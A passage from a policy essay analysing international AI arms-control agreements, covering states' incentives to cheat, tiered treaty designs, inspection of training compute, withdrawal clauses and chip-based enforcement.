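If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 1.35 times the chance of winning. A state therefore gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. Fast detection would keep that chance closer to 50 percent, because the other state could respond quickly.

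In this model, cheating is never worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off as 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67 percent here. Their inequality gives 1 minus that figure, or 33 percent, so on this point the model is more favourable to agreements than they state.

In the model, however, both states follow the same rules. With tiers, a member of the strict tier might fall behind a rival in the weak one even if neither cheats. If that reduces the value of complying from 1 to 0.8, breaking the agreement is the better choice when the chance of winning is above 59 percent. The result also depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If both states are in the same tier but winning is worth 2, the cut-off falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI,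 which makes racing more tempting than it is in the model.

Members of the strict tier could protect themselves by delaying the treaty's entry into force until their main rivals join, but each rival could then block it, as happened with the nuclear test ban. The tier could also offer benefits to its members. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that states in the nuclear and chemical agreements receive help with peaceful uses of the technology. Similar help is unlikely to compensate a government that expects to lose its lead in AI. A state could therefore lose a great deal by joining without its closest rival, though it would probably lose little if both joined.

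### Cheating and false comfort

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat. They expect the rule of law to make American companies comply and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese ones do not. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone down, because it is behind in models and chips. They cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control as precedents.

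The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is another precedent for their view, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg think inspection would fail with AI anyway, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this claim.) Their objection is a good one against rules on how people use AI, but it is weaker against limits on training, because large data centres use a lot of power and inspectors can enter them. If China is short of advanced chips, it also has less capacity for secret training.

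Cheating also matters more in the strict tier. A government that files a false report about a permitted training run gains little, but one that secretly trains far above a limit its rivals obey might develop advanced AI first. Negotiators could therefore accept imperfect checks in the weak tier that would be reckless in the strict one.

The opposite worry is that partial agreements give false comfort. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet biological weapons programme was exposed by defectors rather than through the Biological Weapons Convention. They also describe how inspections under New START stopped in 2022. The United States and Russia both said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but without inspections each was much less able to confirm that the other was doing so.

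Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI is a poor fit for treaties that limit things states can define and monitor. They think the danger depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions people let it influence. Governments could comply fully with a treaty limiting compute while connecting existing models to nuclear warning systems.

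An agreement is most likely to give false comfort when its promises are much stricter than its checks, as with the ban on biological weapons. A reporting agreement is less likely to do so, because few governments would mistake it for a ban. The risk is greater if a strict tier takes effect before its members can verify compliance, or if politicians claim that the weak tier has solved the problem.

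### Leaving an AI agreement

Finke recommends letting a state withdraw from a compute limit on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. The proposal assumes that China and all NATO countries have joined but that some less capable states have not. One of these outsiders might then acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave before that state catches up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

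| Agreement | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, START (1991) | 6 months |
| CCW, nuclear weapons ban | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

The same clause would let a member surprise its partners. If the treaty limited training but not construction, a government could finish its data centre before giving notice. Its partners would then have only four months to respond, which is more than half the current gap between American and Chinese models. Requiring members to register new data centres when construction begins would give partners more warning.

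Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If an outsider later gained such a chance, Finke suggests that members might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. That would be as hard to argue as Ukraine's case for suspending the mine ban, because the change is already foreseen in Finke's proposal.

Under the proposal, the agreement would also end after five years unless the parties had accepted conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it for two more years. This would let states leave without a dispute, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final year preparing for a race.

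A weaker tier to fall back on could make leaving less harmful, as the mines protocol does for Finland and Poland. Suppose states 4 and 9 both accepted 7 units of restraint and one of them leaves. With a weak tier at 3 it keeps 3 units, and without one it keeps none. But the weak tier may also make leaving easier, because the government can tell its critics that it still accepts some limits. If *p* is the chance that a state leaves when there is no weak tier and *q* the chance when there is one, its expected restraint is:

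*without a weak tier: 7 − 7p*

*with a weak tier: 7 − 4q*

The weak tier helps as long as *q* is less than 1.75 times *p*. If a state has a 20 percent chance of leaving when there is no weak tier, adding one could raise that chance to 35 percent before average restraint fell. But the average is the wrong measure for some risks. If any restraint below 7 units allows a catastrophe, falling to 3 is as bad as falling to zero, and the weak tier does harm if it makes exit any more likely.

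If a state left an AI agreement, other states would most want inspections to continue. Leaving the NPT normally ends inspections too, but negotiators of an AI agreement could put the chip registry and inspections in the weak tier, as a separate treaty. A state that abandoned the training limits would then still have inspectors in its data centres, and its rivals would not have to assume the worst.

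Past agreements give mixed evidence on whether inspections would continue. Wasil and colleagues report that after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions increased, but international inspections went on for years. Inspections under New START stopped while the treaty was still in force.

If chips enforced the rules, a state would find it harder to leave suddenly, because it would have to start making ordinary chips again, which would give others time to react. But a state that secretly learned to break the controls could get ahead of rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because everyone could respond as soon as they detected a violation.

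Aarne and Petrie also describe a fallback for when governments fail to renew a chip's rules. The chip would revert to a tighter baseline that allowed only small or previously approved computations. Unlike a weak tier, this would leave a government that refused new rules with less freedom than before, which would discourage it from holding out. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to reject such a system if it could block their frontier research indefinitely.
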